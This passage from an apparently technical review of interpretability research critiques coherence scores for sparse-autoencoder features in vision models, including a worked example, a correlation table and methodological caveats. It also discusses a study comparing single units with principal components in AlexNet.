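A feature counts as active in an image if its strength is above its average on the training images. The similarity of two images is the number of active features they share, divided by the number active in at least one of them. A feature's TMS is the average similarity over up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it.

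Suppose three images activate feature 7, and their sets of active features are {2, 5, 7, 9}, {2, 5, 7, 11} and {7, 20, 31, 40}. The first two images share three of their five distinct features, so their similarity is 0.60. Each of them shares only feature 7 with the third image, out of seven distinct features, for a similarity of 0.14. The TMS of feature 7 is the average of 0.60, 0.14 and 0.14, or about 0.30.

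The TMS is based on the idea that a feature for birds' wings will usually be active alongside features for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic feature will be active alongside a more varied set. However, like the MonoSemanticity score, the TMS would underrate a feature for stripes.

For each of three vision models, the researchers trained 18 SAEs that differed in type, size and the number of features active at once (K, set to 10, 32 or 64). They trained a linear classifier on each SAE's features to recognise the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet. For each class, they set the features with the largest weights to zero and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. They then calculated the correlation between this drop and each SAE's average coherence score:

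| Vision model | Features deleted per class | Correlation with TMS | Correlation with MonoSemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| DINOv3 | 32 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 32 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| BLIP2 | 32 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Most of these correlations are strong, but differences in K, the number of active features per image, could produce them even if coherence and importance were unrelated. When an image has 10 active features instead of 64, each one carries more of the information about the image's class, so deleting one tends to do more damage. A small K also raises the TMS. Two images that share only the feature being scored have a similarity of 1/19, or 0.053, if each has 10 active features, but 1/127, or 0.008, if each has 64. Pach and colleagues found that the MonoSemanticity score also falls as K rises. Comparing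 only SAEs with the same K would remove this problem but leave just six SAEs for each combination of vision model and K.

The study also can't show whether more monosemantic features have more selective effects. Its correlations compare averages for whole SAEs, not individual features, and Filus and Pokuciński report only the loss of accuracy on the target class. A deletion that lowered accuracy by 20 points on every class would look the same as one that lowered it by 20 points on the target class alone. As in the dispute over class-selective units, researchers need to measure the effect on the other classes too.

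The deletions affected a new classifier trained on the SAE's features, not the original vision model. They show which features that classifier relies on, but DINOv3 or CLIP might use the same features differently.

### Units against principal components

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared single units with principal components in AlexNet. They measured how easily people could interpret the units and the components, and how much of the network's activity and performance each set accounted for.

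For the human test, the researchers sampled points along each direction, from low to high activation, and showed an image for each point. The 22 participants saw each sequence both in the correct order and shuffled, and chose the version that changed coherently from left to right. Average accuracy was higher for principal components than for units in every layer, and the differences were largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

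This test measures something slightly different from coherence as most other studies define it. A direction that runs from blue sky to green grass might have an obvious order even though its two ends share no single pattern. Still, the result agrees with the later finding that people find learned dictionary elements easier to understand than units.

The researchers then compared how many directions it takes to describe a layer. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80 per cent of the variation in activations, while it takes 2,782 units to account for the same share. It was certain to take fewer principal components than units, because the method is designed to capture as much variation as possible. The size of the gap shows how strongly the units' activations are correlated, but not how much the components or the units matter to the output.

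Ablation is a better test of influence. Dey and colleagues removed directions, either principal components or individual units, one after another, starting with those that varied most, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing principal components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of units. But the first 42 components contain far more of the layer's variation than any 42 units do, so removing them also changes the activations much more. Removing equal amounts of variation would have tested whether components matter more than units relative to the variation they contain.

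The original comparison is still useful to an analyst who has time to inspect only a few dozen directions, because AlexNet's leading principal components were easier to interpret than its leading units, and removing them damaged the network more. But these results are averages over each set of directions, so they don't show whether the components that people understood best were also the ones whose removal did the most damage.
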